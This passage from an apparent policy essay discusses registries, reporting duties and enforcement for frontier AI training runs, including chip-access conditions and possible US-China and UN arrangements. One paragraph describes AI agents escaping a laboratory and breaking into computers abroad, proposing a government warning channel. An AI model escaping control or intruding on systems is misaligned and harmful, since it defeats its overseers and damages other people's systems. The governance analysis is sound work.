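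Developers would also like to file once instead of many times. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the EU's in a single document, and uses "systemic" risks to mean the kinds of risk covered by each. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has asked governments for "harmonized frameworks". If the EU, California and New York accepted the same form for a training run, a company would save some legal work, and officials could compare the answers. But the saving is small next to the cost of a large run. A shared form would make developers complain less about a duty they already had, but probably wouldn't persuade anyone to report voluntarily.

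Legal protection may matter more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less, with good reason, and a company's lawyers may now advise it not to tell competitors that it has paused a run. A law could state that developers may exchange safety alerts through the registry. It should not cover prices or release dates, because that would protect the sort of agreement that competition law exists to stop.

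Lawmakers could also limit the use of a company's report as evidence against it if the company reported promptly. American aviation does something similar for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty if they report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days to a system run by NASA. For AI, the protection should cover only the act of reporting, so that people harmed by a model could still sue over the harm.

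Some developers want to know that their competitors face the same limits. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back on its own can fall behind, and says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A registry could help reassure it by showing whether others had filed the same safety documents before continuing a run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after it announced the pause, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A company may support such rules partly because smaller competitors would find them harder to meet. Even so, it is useful that a leading developer has asked for a requirement that would also apply to itself.

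These benefits are of little use to a developer that hopes to get ahead by keeping its runs secret. It loses nothing by going without alerts about problems it doesn't think it has, and a confirmed list of everybody's runs would expose it. Voluntary reporting might therefore work for alerts, where the sender reveals little and can expect something in return, but only a legal requirement can produce a complete list of runs.

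The current federal arrangement shows the limits of voluntary oversight. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were going through a voluntary government review whose details hadn't been made public, so outsiders couldn't tell what either company had agreed to. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. The American Enterprise Institute also favours compulsory disclosure as a starting point, because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. Its support is more persuasive because it is generally wary of regulation.

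Governments could enforce the duty with something stronger than a fine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. A developer might be willing to pay New York's fine of $1,000 a day, but it can't train a frontier model without chips. Officials would hesitate to impose such a severe penalty over a late form, so they would also need smaller ones for ordinary violations.

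### Would rival states report to each other?

Under Belfield's plan, developers would notify their government before a frontier training run and later submit a risk assessment. They might eventually need approval to start a run. Data center owners would report how customers used their chips, and auditors would check those reports. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would make these national systems consistent and monitor them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips.

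One advantage of the plan over nuclear controls is that a few governments could enforce the chip agreement. Many steps in AI chip production depend on only one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each nuclear-related good that exporting countries control. But Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger training runs, and says the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Both have been happening to some extent since 2024, although frontier developers still want all the chips they can get.

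Chips would also be an awkward incentive for China. The United States already restricts China's access to the best ones, so a threat to withhold them would influence China less than other countries. An offer to supply them would be more persuasive, but the United States would have to give up controls that it regards as protecting its lead. China might also reasonably doubt that a future US president would keep the bargain.

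The American position in 2026 is mixed. At a meeting in September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on AI safety, as Condon reported. Trump later told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", and said that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot. These statements are compatible if the agreement covers only warnings. They leave little room for a shared registry of training runs, which many in Washington would see as the first step towards limiting them.

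Each government has other reasons to refuse. A list of American runs would give China information its spies would otherwise have to steal. Washington could learn from a list of Chinese runs how much computing power China had assembled despite the export controls, and perhaps where the controls were failing. Each government would also suspect the other of leaving out its military projects. A country that suspects another of leaving satellites off a list can look for them itself, as France did with its Graves radar, but neither government could do the same for a training run hidden in an ordinary building.

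The American and Chinese governments also have reasons to accept a channel for warning each other about escaped AI agents. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country can break into computers in another, whose government may mistake this for a deliberate attack. The first government could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by quickly acknowledging the agent, explaining that it didn't order the break-in, and describing how to block it. Australia, an American ally, had to wait three months for such a message from an American company. The two governments could set up the channel without telling each other about any training runs, and it would fit what Trump and Xi agreed in September.

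They could also exchange a few totals. Each might state once a year how many runs above 10^26 operations its developers had declared, without names, sites or dates. The other side couldn't check the number, so it would be of little use at first. But an official total would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies a specific claim to contradict.

The United Nations would be an obvious place to keep such declarations, because it has kept them for satellites since the 1960s. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. That is very fast by UN standards, since its treaty on registering satellites came more than a decade after it first asked for launch reports. Independent oversight would be harder still to agree on, because UN staff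 have never had authority to question what a state says about its satellites. A voluntary register of declared runs could probably meet Guterres's deadline if governments wanted one, and it could start with whichever countries were willing.
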